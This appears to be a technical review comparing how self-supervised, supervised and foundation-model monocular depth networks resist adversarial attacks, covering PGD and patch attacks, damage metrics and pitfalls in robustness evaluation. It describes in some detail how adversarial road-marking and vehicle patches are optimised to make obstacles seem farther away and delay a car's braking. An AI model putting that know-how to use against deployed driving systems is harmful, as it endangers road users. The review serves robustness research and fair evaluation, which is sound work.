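# How self-supervised, supervised and foundation-model depth estimators differ in their vulnerability to adversarial attack

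## How single-image depth networks are trained, built and attacked

Monocular depth estimation takes a single photograph and predicts a depth map, which gives the distance to the surface visible at each pixel. Cars and robots use these maps because one camera costs less than a laser scanner or a calibrated pair of cameras. Some networks return metric depth, in metres. Others return relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and often an unknown shift (researchers call depth with both unknowns affine-invariant).

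Researchers usually sort single-image depth networks into three kinds. Self-supervised networks learn from video or stereo pairs, without measured depth. Supervised networks learn to match depth measurements, mostly from lidar (a scanner that times laser pulses) or a depth camera. Foundation models are large pretrained networks, usually transformers, that learn from many datasets so that they work on unfamiliar scenes. In an adversarial attack, an attacker optimises a change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, to make the predicted depth wrong. It is hard to establish whether the three kinds differ in vulnerability because the first two are defined by the source of their training targets and the third mostly by size.

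### Why one image leaves depth open

If $p=(u,v,1)$ is a pixel and the matrix $K$ contains the camera's focal length and optical centre, then every 3D point that lands on that pixel has the form $P = D\,K^{-1}p$, where the depth $D$ can be any positive number. The pixel therefore determines the point's direction but not its distance. The other pixels do not help, since a scene ten times larger and ten times further away produces the same picture. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further ambiguity that comes from the lens, which is that two cameras with different fields of view can take nearly the same picture of a room from different distances.

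A single-image depth network has to rely on regularities in its training data, such as perspective, shading and the usual size of a car, and an attacker can imitate or disturb those cues. In *Beware of Road Markings*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed how strongly the predicted depth of a chosen region in a driving scene responds to each pixel of the input. In all eight networks they tested, the predicted depth of an object depended heavily on the road near it, even where the road and the object did not touch. They suggest that the networks use the road as a scale for judging the depth of objects on it, because lanes run towards a vanishing point and keep a constant width. This is plausible, but the method shows only which pixels affect the prediction, not why they do.

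### Learning from reconstruction

Self-supervised training replaces measured depth with a consistency check between frames. The standard example is Monodepth2, which Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*. The depth network receives a target frame $I_t$ and predicts its depth $D_t$. A second network receives two frames and predicts the camera motion $T$ between them. Each target pixel $p_t$ then goes out into 3D at its predicted depth, moves with the camera, and lands at a position $p_s$ in the neighbouring frame:

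$$p_s \sim K\,T_{t\to s}\,D_t(p_t)\,K^{-1}p_t$$

Reading off the neighbour's colours at all these positions gives a synthetic copy of the target frame. If depth and motion are right and nothing in the scene has moved, the copy matches the original. The photometric loss measures the mismatch:

$$pe(I_a,I_b)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\bigl(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(I_a,I_b)\bigr)+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert I_a-I_b\rVert_1,\qquad \alpha=0.85$$

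SSIM is an index of structural similarity that compares small windows instead of single pixels. The complete loss is

$$L=\mu\,\min_{s}\,pe(I_t,I_{s\to t})+\lambda L_{\text{smooth}},\qquad \lambda=0.001$$

The minimum is taken over the previous and next frames, so a pixel hidden in one can still be matched in the other. The binary mask $\mu$ drops pixels that already match the neighbouring frame without warping, such as those on a car that keeps pace with the camera. The smoothness term discourages jumps in depth where the image has no edge.

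This signal covers most of the image, but it is ambiguous. On a blank wall, many wrong depths reconstruct the frame as well as the right one. Video alone also cannot determine scale, because multiplying all depths and the camera's translation by the same factor leaves $p_s$ unchanged. Stereo pairs remove the scale ambiguity because the distance between the two cameras is known.

Monodepth2's encoder starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of human-labelled photographs, so "self-supervised" describes only its depth targets. The reconstruction check is used only during training. At test time, Monodepth2 predicts depth from a single image, with no second frame that could expose an error.

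### Learning from measured depth

Supervised training compares prediction and measurement directly. AdaBins, which Bhat, Alhashim and Wonka (2020) presented in *AdaBins*, uses a loss on logarithms of depth that goes back to earlier work by Eigen and colleagues:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}}=\alpha\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_i g_i^2-\frac{\lambda}{T^2}\Bigl(\sum_i g_i\Bigr)^2},\qquad g_i=\log\tilde d_i-\log d_i$$

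Here $\tilde d_i$ is the predicted depth, $d_i$ is the measured depth, $T$ is the number of pixels with a measurement, $\lambda=0.85$ and $\alpha=10$. The expression under the root equals the variance of the log errors plus $(1-\lambda)$ times their squared mean. With $\lambda=1$, a network could make every depth 20% too large without any penalty. With $\lambda=0.85$, such a uniform error keeps 15% of its weight, which is enough to make the network predict depth in metres while still penalising errors in the shape of the scene more heavily.

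Lidar is accurate but sparse. In KITTI, the driving dataset used in most of this literature, it covers about 5% of the pixels in an image, according to Liu, Lyu and colleagues, and the network has to fill in the rest by generalising. Neither exact targets on a few pixels nor less exact targets on nearly all of them imply that a network is robust.

### Learning from mixed data and pseudo-labels

Depth data from beyond streets and living rooms comes in incompatible forms. Laser scans give metres. Reconstructions from many photographs give depth without a scale. Stereo pairs from the web or from 3D films give disparity, the sideways displacement between the two views, which behaves like inverse depth with an unknown scale and shift. Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained their network MiDaS on such a mixture by removing scale and shift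 before the comparison. For a disparity map $d$ with $M$ valid pixels they compute

$$t(d)=\mathrm{median}(d),\qquad s(d)=\frac1M\sum_i|d_i-t(d)|,\qquad \hat d=\frac{d-t(d)}{s(d)}$$

and apply this to the prediction and to the target $d^*$ alike. The scale-and-shift-invariant loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{ssi}=\frac{1}{2M}\sum_i\bigl|\hat d_i-\hat d_i^{*}\bigr|$$

One version of the loss drops the largest 20% of errors in each image, because bad labels should not influence training at all. A second term compares gradients at four resolutions to keep edges sharp. A network trained with this loss can output $2d+5$ instead of $d$ without increasing the loss, so its raw values have no units. The five training sets range from 3,600 to 1.5 million images.

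*Depth Anything* (2024) keeps the normalised loss but uses more images. A teacher network first learns from 1.5 million labelled images in six datasets. It then predicts depth for about 62 million unlabelled photographs, and a student network trains on these predictions (pseudo-labels) along with the original labels. In pilot runs, the extra images brought no improvement. They became useful when the student's inputs were distorted with colour changes, blur and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, while the teacher labelled the clean versions.

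The CutMix step resembles a patch attack. The loss treats the pasted rectangle and its surroundings separately, which trains the student to keep its depth predictions outside the rectangle unchanged. But the rectangles come from ordinary photographs and are not optimised to cause errors. A further loss term keeps the student's features close to those of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on unlabelled images. DINOv2's weights also initialise the encoder.

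*Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) trains its student models without measured depth values before any fine-tuning to metres, because depth sensors misread glass and stereo matching fails on surfaces without texture. The teacher, a DINOv2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, learns only from 595,000 synthetic images, for which the rendering software supplies exact depth. It then labels 62 million real photographs, and the students, which have 25 million to 1.3 billion parameters, learn from those pseudo-labels alone. On a benchmark of transparent objects, V2 scored 83.6%, compared with 53.5% for the first Depth Anything and 25.9% for MiDaS.

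The current version, which Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Depth Anything 3*, accepts one image or many. Its teacher is again purely synthetic. Where a real scene comes with sparse or noisy measurements $D$, the teacher's relative depth $\tilde D$ takes its scale and shift from them,

$$(\hat s,\hat t)=\arg\min_{s>0,\,t}\sum_{p} m_p\bigl(s\tilde D_p+t-D_p\bigr)^2$$

with $m_p$ marking the valid pixels, and $\hat s\tilde D+\hat t$ becomes the training target. The fit uses a procedure that ignores outliers. Training runs for 200,000 steps and switches from the measured depth to these labels after 120,000. Lin and colleagues also trained a separate single-image student on teacher labels only. It predicts depth, whereas V2 predicts disparity, and an attack that pushes an object away raises the first number and lowers the second.

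MiDaS and Depth Anything are both supervised, so they do not add a third kind of training signal to the other two. MiDaS learns from measured or reconstructed depth. Depth Anything is supervised indirectly, through a teacher model that was itself trained on depth targets.

### Convolutional encoders, transformers and DPT

These networks have an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into a depth map. A convolutional encoder slides small filters over the image and shrinks the result stage by stage. A filter in the first layer responds to a few neighbouring pixels, and deeper filters cover more of the image because each of their inputs summarises a region. Monodepth2 uses ResNet-18, a compact encoder with 11 million parameters. Monodepth2's decoder enlarges the features again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the encoder.

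A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, typically 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a vector called a token. An image of 384 by 384 pixels yields 576 tokens. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, so any square can influence any other from the first layer on. The number of tokens stays the same from layer to layer.

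*Vision Transformers for Dense Prediction* (Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun, 2021) proposed the Dense Prediction Transformer, or DPT, whose decoder turns the tokens into a depth map. In the large version, which has 24 transformer layers, the decoder takes the tokens after layers 5, 12, 18 and 24 and puts each set back into the grid of the original squares. It resamples the four grids to different resolutions, with the coarsest for the deepest layer. Convolutional blocks merge them step by step, doubling the resolution each time, and a small convolutional head produces the depth values. So a "transformer" depth network of this type has a transformer encoder and a convolutional decoder. The hybrid version also runs the image through a convolutional ResNet-50 before the transformer layers.

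The same paper separates the effect of training data from that of architecture, though for accuracy and not for attacks. DPT uses the MiDaS loss but trains on a larger mixture of about 1.4 million images. The original MiDaS misjudged depth by more than a factor of 1.25 on 23.9% of KITTI pixels. When Ranftl, Bochkovskiy and Koltun retrained it on the larger mixture, the figure fell to 16.1%. The hybrid and large DPT networks, trained on the same mixture, reached 11.6% and 8.5%. About half of the improvement from the original MiDaS to the large DPT network therefore came from the data rather than the transformer.

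In the road experiment, Liu, Wu and colleagues found that the predicted depth of an object depends on nearby road pixels that are not part of it, both in networks they class as convolutional and in those they class as transformers. The experiment did not compare how far that influence reaches, so it does not settle whether a disturbance in one corner of the image spreads further through a transformer, as one might expect from self-attention.

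Architecture and training signal can also be chosen independently. Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers in Unsupervised Structure-from-Motion*, combined Monodepth2's photometric loss with a transformer encoder and a decoder adapted from DPT. They tried all four pairings of convolutional and transformer networks for depth and camera motion, and the average relative error on KITTI stayed between 0.111 and 0.113.

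### How an attacker changes the output

A norm-bounded perturbation alters the whole image, but no pixel by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=8/255$, for example, no colour value moves by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The usual way to find a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Let $f$ be the depth network, $x$ the clean image and $\mathcal{L}$ a quantity the attacker wants to increase, such as the mean predicted depth of the car ahead. Starting at $x$ or at a random point close to it, the attacker repeats

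$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Bigl(x^{k}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f(x^{k})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise $\mathcal{L}$. The sign function makes the step the same size, $\eta$, for every pixel, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips any change that exceeds the budget. In an untargeted attack, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error against the true depth or against the network's prediction on the clean image. A targeted attack instead moves against the gradient to reduce the error against a chosen false depth map.

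In a patch attack, the attacker changes only one visible region of the image. With a mask $M$ that is 1 inside the region, the attacked image is $\hat x=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta$, where $\delta$ is the patch. The patch is limited in area and position, but the colours inside it may change a great deal, which is why it can survive printing. Liu, Wu and colleagues optimise their patch over 500 or 1,000 steps using a method closely related to PGD, with a penalty that keeps it looking like a road marking. They insert cars, pedestrians and roadblocks at random during the optimisation, so that one patch on the road affects whatever stands behind it. Their main goal is to make obstacles seem further away, which delays braking. Making obstacles seem closer would cause a car to brake unnecessarily.

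Both recipes need the victim network's gradient. An attack with access to the network's weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. Liu, Wu and colleagues justify assuming this access for cars by noting that an attacker can rent the same model of car and reverse-engineer its software. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access but can optimise against another network, the surrogate, and hope that the result transfers to the victim.

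### Three axes behind the three labels

The table lists the training signal, architecture and amount of depth training data for eight frequently attacked networks. GLPN is the supervised network that Kim, Ka and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Global-Local Path Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation with Vertical CutDepth*.

| Network | Training signal | Architecture | Depth training data |
|---|---|---|---|
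| Monodepth2 | Photometric loss on video, stereo pairs or both | Convolutional (ResNet-18) | KITTI |
| DepthHints | Photometric loss plus depth proposals from classical stereo matching | Convolutional | KITTI |
| ManyDepth | Photometric loss on video | Convolutional; can use several frames at test time | Driving video, mainly KITTI |
| AdaBins | Regression to measured depth | Convolutional encoder and decoder, then a small transformer | About 26,000 KITTI images, or 50,000 indoor images |
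| GLPN | Regression to measured depth | Hierarchical transformer encoder, light decoder | One dataset at a time, indoor or driving |
| MiDaS | Scale-and-shift-invariant loss on measured or reconstructed depth | Convolutional in versions 1 and 2, both types later | Five mixed datasets at first, more later |
| DPT | Same loss as MiDaS; some versions fine-tuned on KITTI | Transformer encoder, convolutional decoder | About 1.4 million mixed images |
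| Depth Anything (V1, V2) | Same type of loss, mostly or entirely on pseudo-labels | DINOv2 transformer encoder, DPT decoder | 62 million pseudo-labelled images, plus 1.5 million labelled (V1) or 595,000 synthetic for the teacher (V2) |

The three self-supervised networks are all convolutional and learned from driving scenes. The foundation models all learned from mixed data and, except for early MiDaS, have transformer encoders. Comparing Monodepth2 with Depth Anything therefore changes every column of the table at once, as well as the encoder's pretraining, which the table omits. Monodepth2's encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, while Depth Anything's comes from DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images according to *Marigold* (Ke, Qu and colleagues, 2025). The foundation-model category is broader still because it ordinarily includes Marigold itself, an image generator converted to estimate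 depth using only about 74,000 synthetic samples.

The categories overlap. DepthHints and MiDaS both take part of their training signal from stereo matching, although researchers classify them differently. The name "MiDaS" also covers several architectures, since *MiDaS v3.1* (2023) offers a range of convolutional and transformer encoders.

Liu, Wu and colleagues sort depth networks into a convolutional group (Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth) and a transformer group (MiDaS, AdaBins, GLPN, Depth Anything and DPT). Every network in the first group learns from reconstruction and every network in the second from depth targets, so a gap between the groups could come from the training signal as easily as from the architecture. The transformer group also varies in architecture. AdaBins is a convolutional network with a transformer of 5.8 million parameters at the end. For MiDaS they cite the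 original paper, whose network was convolutional, and for "DPT" they cite the DINOv2 paper, so the network they attacked may be a DINOv2 encoder with a depth head rather than the 2021 DPT.

A few pairs come closer to a controlled comparison. Monodepth2 and AdaBins are both mainly convolutional and can both be trained on KITTI, but they differ in training signal, and AdaBins also has a larger encoder and an added transformer. The retrained MiDaS and DPT share a loss and a dataset but differ in architecture. The most controlled comparison is between Monodepth2 and the transformer version that Chawla and colleagues built, which share the same photometric loss, driving data and ImageNet pretraining.

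## How the fragility of two depth networks can be compared

A comparison of fragility depends on how researchers measure the damage and how thoroughly they attack each network, even for a well-matched pair such as Monodepth2 and its transformer version. Published studies differ on both, and some use the same name for measures with different units.

### Measures of damage

Let $d_i$ be the depth a network predicts at pixel $i$ of the clean image, $d'_i$ its prediction after the attack, and $r_i$ a reference value. Over the $n$ pixels of the target, which may be one car or the whole image, three common measures are

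$$E_d=\frac1n\sum_i|d'_i-r_i|,\qquad \mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(d'_i-r_i)^2},\qquad \mathrm{AbsRel}=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|d'_i-r_i|}{r_i}$$

$E_d$ is the mean depth error, in metres if the network predicts metres. RMSE, the root mean square error, gives more weight to large errors. Suppose one attack changes the predicted depth of all 100 pixels of an object by 1 m and another changes ten of them by 10 m. The mean error is 1 m in both cases, but RMSE is 1 m in the first and 3.2 m in the second. AbsRel, the absolute relative error, divides each error by the reference depth, so an error of 6 m counts five times as much at 12 m as at 60 m.

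The mean relative shift ratio (MRSR), which Liu, Wu and colleagues introduced with their road-marking attack, keeps the sign of the change:

$$\xi_r=\frac{\sum_i (d'_i-d_i)}{\sum_i d_i}$$

A positive value means the object seems further away. Because changes in opposite directions cancel, an attack that badly distorts an object's shape can still score zero.

The affected region ratio is the share of the target's pixels whose prediction changes by more than a threshold. Four papers set widely different thresholds, so their ratios are not comparable. Liu, Wu and colleagues count a pixel if its depth exceeds 1.14 times the clean value. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) requires a change of at least 10 m. The threshold is 0.1 in *SAAM* (2023) and 0.01 in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation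 via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024).

Metrics with the same name may also use different units. Cheng and colleagues put a patch on a vehicle and report mean depth errors of 16.84 m for Monodepth2, 15.23 m for DepthHints and 6.31 m for ManyDepth. For the same three networks, *APARATE* (2023) reports mean depth errors of 0.46, 0.37 and 0.30 with its smallest patch, evidently on a different scale. Its affected region ratios for that patch are 0.97, 0.95 and 0.97, which are too close to the maximum of 1 to distinguish the networks.

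### Error against the truth and shift from the clean output

If the reference $r_i$ is the true depth, the measure shows how wrong the network is after the attack. The reference can also be the network's own prediction on the clean image, which shows how far the attack moved the output. Cheng and colleagues and *ODDR* (2023), a paper on defending against patches, both use the clean prediction and call it the ground truth.

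*Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations* (Nugent, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy stability from self-consistency in a benchmark of rendered scenes with varied lighting, materials, camera and objects. The paper defines accuracy stability as the variance of the error against the true depth across versions of a scene, and self-consistency as the average squared difference between the predictions on the altered and original scenes. If the true geometry stays the same, a perfectly self-consistent network also has perfectly stable accuracy, but stable accuracy does not guarantee self-consistency. For example, if a network places an object that is 12 m away at 15 m before an attack and at 9 m after it, the error is 3 m both times, although the prediction has moved by 6 m.

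In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) optimised scratches on a camera's front cover so that headlights produce misleading streaks. On clean night images, Monodepth2 placed vehicles 11.23% too close on average. A scratch designed to make them appear farther away shifted this error by 8.52 percentage points, leaving them only 2.71% too close. Judged by the final error, the attack improved the network's accuracy, so the paper reports the attacked error minus the clean error.

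The shift alone can also mislead, because a network that returned the same depth map for every photograph would have a shift of zero and be useless. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, ask for accuracy on clean inputs for a similar reason. The shift is the main measure of how easily an attacker can distort a network's output, and the clean error shows whether that output was accurate enough to be useful without an attack.

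### The scale problem

Liu, Wu and colleagues designed MRSR because networks that predict relative depth return numbers on very different scales. MRSR cancels an unknown scale factor, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but not an unknown shift, which appears only in the denominator. The table shows five networks on which an attack has the same effect, changing an object's apparent depth from 12 m to 18 m.

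| Output of the network | Before | After | MRSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in metres | 12 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Three times the depth | 36 | 54 | 0.50 |
| Depth plus 12 | 24 | 30 | 0.25 |
| Depth minus 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Inverse depth | 0.083 | 0.056 | −0.33 |

In general, if the output is $ad+b$ and the object's true MRSR is $\xi$, the raw output gives

$$\xi'=\xi\cdot\frac{a\bar d}{a\bar d+b}$$

where $\bar d$ is the object's mean clean depth. Since training with a scale-and-shift-invariant loss leaves $b$ arbitrary, two equally fragile networks can differ in raw MRSR by any factor. The affected region ratio has the same defect. A move from 12 m to 14 m is a rise of 17% and passes the threshold of 1.14, but with 12 units added to the output it is a rise of 8% and fails.

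Using inverse depth instead of depth changes the range of the measured relative change as well as its sign. An attack that makes an object appear farther away can reduce its inverse depth by at most 100%, while the MRSR of depth has no upper limit.

Researchers can use MRSR to compare networks fairly only if they first convert each pixel's output to the same kind of depth. Liu, Wu and colleagues interpret an average MRSR of 1.507 over eight networks as a change in depth from 12 m to 30 m. This is correct only for outputs proportional to depth, but MiDaS and the first two versions of Depth Anything normally return disparity with an unknown shift.

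### How alignment can hide damage

Researchers convert relative depth by fitting a scale $a$ and a shift $b$ to the ground truth, usually by least squares. For networks that return depth $d$, Nugent and colleagues use $ad+b$. For networks that return disparity $\rho$, they fit $a$ and $b$ to the true disparity and then compute depth as $1/(a\rho+b)$. This is reasonable on clean images, but fitting again after an attack can remove part of the damage along with the unknown scale.

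Suppose a car at 12 m fills half the pixels of a picture and a wall at 30 m fills the rest. An attack changes the car's predicted depth to 18 m and leaves the wall's at 30 m. If the evaluator then refits only the scale, least squares gives $a=0.912$. The car's predicted depth becomes 16.4 m, so its error falls from 6 m to 4.4 m, but the wall gains an error of 2.6 m that the attack did not cause. If the evaluator refits both scale and shift, $a=1.5$ and $b=-15$ map 18 to 12 and 30 to 30, which removes all the error. A real scene contains many depths, so a refit rarely removes all of it. But because the refit minimises the squared error, it can only make the network look the same or better on that measure.

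The fit is most likely to hide an attack's effect when it uses only the target's pixels, as in Nugent and colleagues' scores for single objects. That suits their benchmark, which tests whether a network recovers an object's shape under ordinary changes. But if an attack made a whole car appear farther away, the fit would cancel the added distance.

He and colleagues avoid this by computing the conversion from the clean image and applying it unchanged to the attacked one. One of their networks, DCPI-Depth, predicts depth with an unknown scale. They divide the median lidar depth by the median clean prediction in a box twice the size of the target's, then multiply both the clean and the attacked outputs by that ratio. For a network with an unknown shift as well, the same approach would take both $a$ and $b$ from the clean image.

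This solution has drawbacks. Nugent and colleagues do not compute self-consistency for networks with unknown scale and shift, because they see no clear way to choose the two constants for the original prediction without using the ground truth. Fixing the constants with lidar makes the measured change in depth depend partly on how well the clean prediction fits. Converting disparity to depth also turns a small change in $a\rho+b$ near zero into an enormous change in depth. They cap depth at 1,000 m, but one pixel at that cap still adds about 1 m to the mean error of an object with 1,000 pixels, so it helps to report the median too.

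### Equal conditions for the attack

Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness as the worst-case loss within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\bigl(f(x'),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures the size of the change to the image $x$, and $y$ is the reference output. Finding the true maximum is usually intractable. An attack may not find the most harmful image, so the damage it causes is a lower bound on the maximum. If an attack shifts network A's output by 50% and network B's by 20%, B may still be more fragile if the attack on it stopped too early.

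The attacks on the two networks must first have the same budget. For a norm-bounded perturbation, this is the same limit $\varepsilon$ on the same colour scale, before any normalisation inside the network. For a patch, it is the same area, distance and penalty for looking conspicuous. When Cheng and colleagues raised the weight of that penalty from 0.1 to 100 on Monodepth2, with the patch in the same place, the mean depth error fell from 11.09 to 0.65. Liu, Wu and colleagues used different weights across their eight networks, with 100 for Monodepth2, DepthHints, ManyDepth and DPT, and 50 for the other four.

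A larger image also allows a larger total perturbation under the same budget $\varepsilon$. If every colour value changes by the full $\varepsilon$, the perturbation's Euclidean norm grows with the square root of the number of values. An image of 320 by 1024 pixels has 2.2 times as many values as one of 384 by 384, so its perturbation can be about 1.5 times as large. If all networks are given images of one size, some will run at a size they did not train on and may lose clean accuracy. It may be better to apply the budget to one original image and let each network resize it, with the gradient passing through the resizing step.

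He et al. compare the depth shifts from their own attack, about 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night, with shifts of 10.1 m, 10.4 m and 2.7 m from three other physical attacks. They treat this as an order-of-magnitude comparison because the set-ups, victim networks and averaging methods all differ between the papers.

### Enough steps, the right loss and a tuned attack

An attack has converged when more computation no longer makes it more effective. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate does not rise. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used 100 to 10,000 steps, as needed. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a ten-step attack on a depth network with a DINOv2 encoder, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget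 of 8/255. A pixel can reach the limit in four steps, which leaves six for refinement. Ten steps may be enough, but confirming this would require a longer run.

The search used by He and colleagues needs no gradients and tries candidate scratches one by one. The scratch brought vehicles 23.9% closer in Monodepth2's night predictions with 20 trials, 29.1% closer with 100, and 33.4% closer with 200. The attack was still improving, so a gap of a few percentage points between two networks at 100 trials would mean little. Using the same number of steps for every network does not guarantee a fair comparison either, because one network may take longer to attack than another. Liu, Wu and colleagues allowed MiDaS and DPT up to 1,000 steps and the other six networks 500, which is defensible if each attack had converged by then.

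The attacker's loss can matter as much as the number of steps. On Monodepth2, with the patch in a fixed position, Cheng and colleagues measured a mean error of 8.47 m when the attack targeted only the patch's depth and 14.95 m when it targeted the whole vehicle's. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) describes a related weakness of plain PGD, which sums the loss over all pixels and so can keep increasing the error where the prediction is already wrong while leaving other pixels intact. The CosPGD attack gives more weight to pixels whose prediction still agrees with the truth. For depth, Liu, Wu and colleagues similarly double the weight of pixels whose predicted depth has changed less than average.

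In a comparison, the loss should also match the reported measure and be computed on the converted depth, not on each network's raw output. Otherwise the attacker optimises an error in metres for one network and in inverse metres for another. If the loss is the distance from the clean prediction, the attack needs a random starting point, because that loss is at its minimum on the clean image and its gradient there gives no useful direction.

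Finally, an attack tuned on one network may suit another badly. *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation* contains a striking example, which compares Monodepth2 with DepthHints under three ways of positioning a patch on a vehicle:

| Position of the patch | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved step by step, using an earlier method | 13.90 m | 2.51 m | 5.5 |
| Fixed in one of nine regions (region 5) | 14.95 m | 7.70 m | 1.9 |
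| Optimised for each network with the paper's own method | 16.84 m | 15.23 m | 1.1 |

DepthHints looks several times more robust than Monodepth2 when the attack does only a weak search for the patch position. Most of that advantage disappears once the attack finds a good position for each network. The comparison also depends on the target. A patch in region 1 of a pedestrian caused a larger error in DepthHints (11.78 m) than in Monodepth2 (10.20 m).

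An adaptive attack is designed for the particular system under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents such attacks on thirteen defences. Most involved writing a better loss, choosing a way to minimise it, and repeating both steps using what was learned from the last attempt. A depth network's output format, preprocessing and architecture can also require a different attack, even if the network has no defence.

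### Misleading gradients

A gradient-based attack can also fail because the gradient is useless, even though harmful images exist within the budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven depended on it. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

Gradient-based attacks can fail when a network includes operations without a usable derivative, uses randomness at test time, or runs such a long chain of computation that gradients vanish or explode. A network can have these properties even if nobody designed it to resist attacks. For example, rounding an image's colour values to whole numbers before it enters the network removes the usable derivative. Marigold, a depth estimator converted from an image generator, starts from random noise and in its original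 form refines the result over several passes, so it combines randomness with a long computation. An attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and can average gradients over many random draws. If the researchers did neither, a high robustness score for such a network is little evidence that it resists attack.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, which carry over to depth as follows:

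- A single large gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Random noise within the budget causes damage that the gradient-based attack fails to find.
- A larger budget does not increase the damage.
- The damage stays small even with an unlimited budget, although the attacker could then replace the whole photograph with another one.

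A network can pass all five tests and still have misleading gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that inject random noise. The tests are still worth running, even when the assumed attacker has full access. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code was enough to break a defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers had skipped gradient-free attacks because their assumed attacker uses gradients, but the purpose of these attacks here is to check the gradients, whichever attacker a study assumes.

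Using several attacks helps if they differ enough. *DispBench* (2025), a benchmark for networks that estimate disparity, includes both BIM and PGD, which Carlini and colleagues consider nearly identical apart from PGD's random start. They also recommend taking the result of the most successful attack on each image, then averaging across images. If one attack works on half the images and a second works on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every image.

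### A checklist for rankings

Weak attacks undermine claims of robustness more than claims of fragility. If an attack within the stated budget moves a car by 10 m, the network is fragile however the attacker found the perturbation, whereas a small shift may only reflect a poor attack. With that in mind, a ranking of depth networks deserves trust to the extent that:

1. The researchers converted all outputs to the same kind of depth and took any scale and shift from the clean image alone.
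2. They report the clean error as well as the shift caused by the attack.
3. Perturbation budget, patch area, camouflage penalty and image size are equal, and the order of the networks holds at more than one budget.
4. Doubling the number of steps barely changes the result for any of the networks.
5. The attack maximises the quantity in the results table, and the researchers tuned it for each network, including the position of a patch.
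6. White-box attacks do more damage than random noise, gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from other networks.
7. The gap between the networks is larger than the changes that come from a different target, patch position or optimiser.
8. The networks differ in only one of training signal, architecture and training data, if the ranking is meant to explain the gap.

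## Resistance to ordinary image damage and resistance to an attacker

Researchers use the word "robust" for three properties of a depth network. In the title of the MiDaS paper, it means accuracy on datasets that were absent from training. In studies of natural corruption, it means accuracy on images with fog, blur, noise or other damage that no one designed to cause errors. In studies of attacks, it means accuracy on images that someone has altered to do the most harm. Large pretrained networks do well on unfamiliar scenes, but this does not imply that they resist attacks.

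### Average damage and worst-case damage

A test on new scenes or corrupted images estimates an average error over many inputs. Robustness to attack, as Carlini and colleagues define it, depends on the most harmful input within a budget. A linear approximation gives an idea of how far apart the two can be. Let $g$ be the gradient of a car's mean predicted depth with respect to the $n$ colour values of the image. A small change $\delta$ then shifts the predicted depth by about $g^{\top}\delta$. If every value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$. An attacker who picks every sign to match the gradient gets $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ instead, and

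$$\frac{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1}{\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2}\le\sqrt{n}$$

with equality when all entries of $g$ have the same size. A colour image of 192 by 640 pixels has 368,640 values, so the ratio can reach 607. If random noise typically moves the car by 1 cm, an attack with the same $\varepsilon$ could move it by 6 m, as long as the approximation holds.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved bounds for nonlinear image classifiers that explain why a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack. The bounds depend on how sharply the classifier's decision boundary curves. They also cover an intermediate case, in which the attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random $m$-dimensional subspace of the $n$-dimensional input space. In the linear approximation, this attacker can shift the classifier's output about $\sqrt{m/n}$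 times as far as an unrestricted attacker with the same Euclidean budget. An attacker who controls even a few dimensions can therefore do more damage than random noise of the same size.

A network that does badly under some natural corruption is also vulnerable to an attacker who can produce that corruption, because the worst error over a set of inputs is at least as large as the average error. A network that does well may still fail on a harmful input that the test never sampled. A network could also fail in dense fog yet withstand an attack that changes each pixel by at most 8/255, because fog changes many pixels by much more than that.

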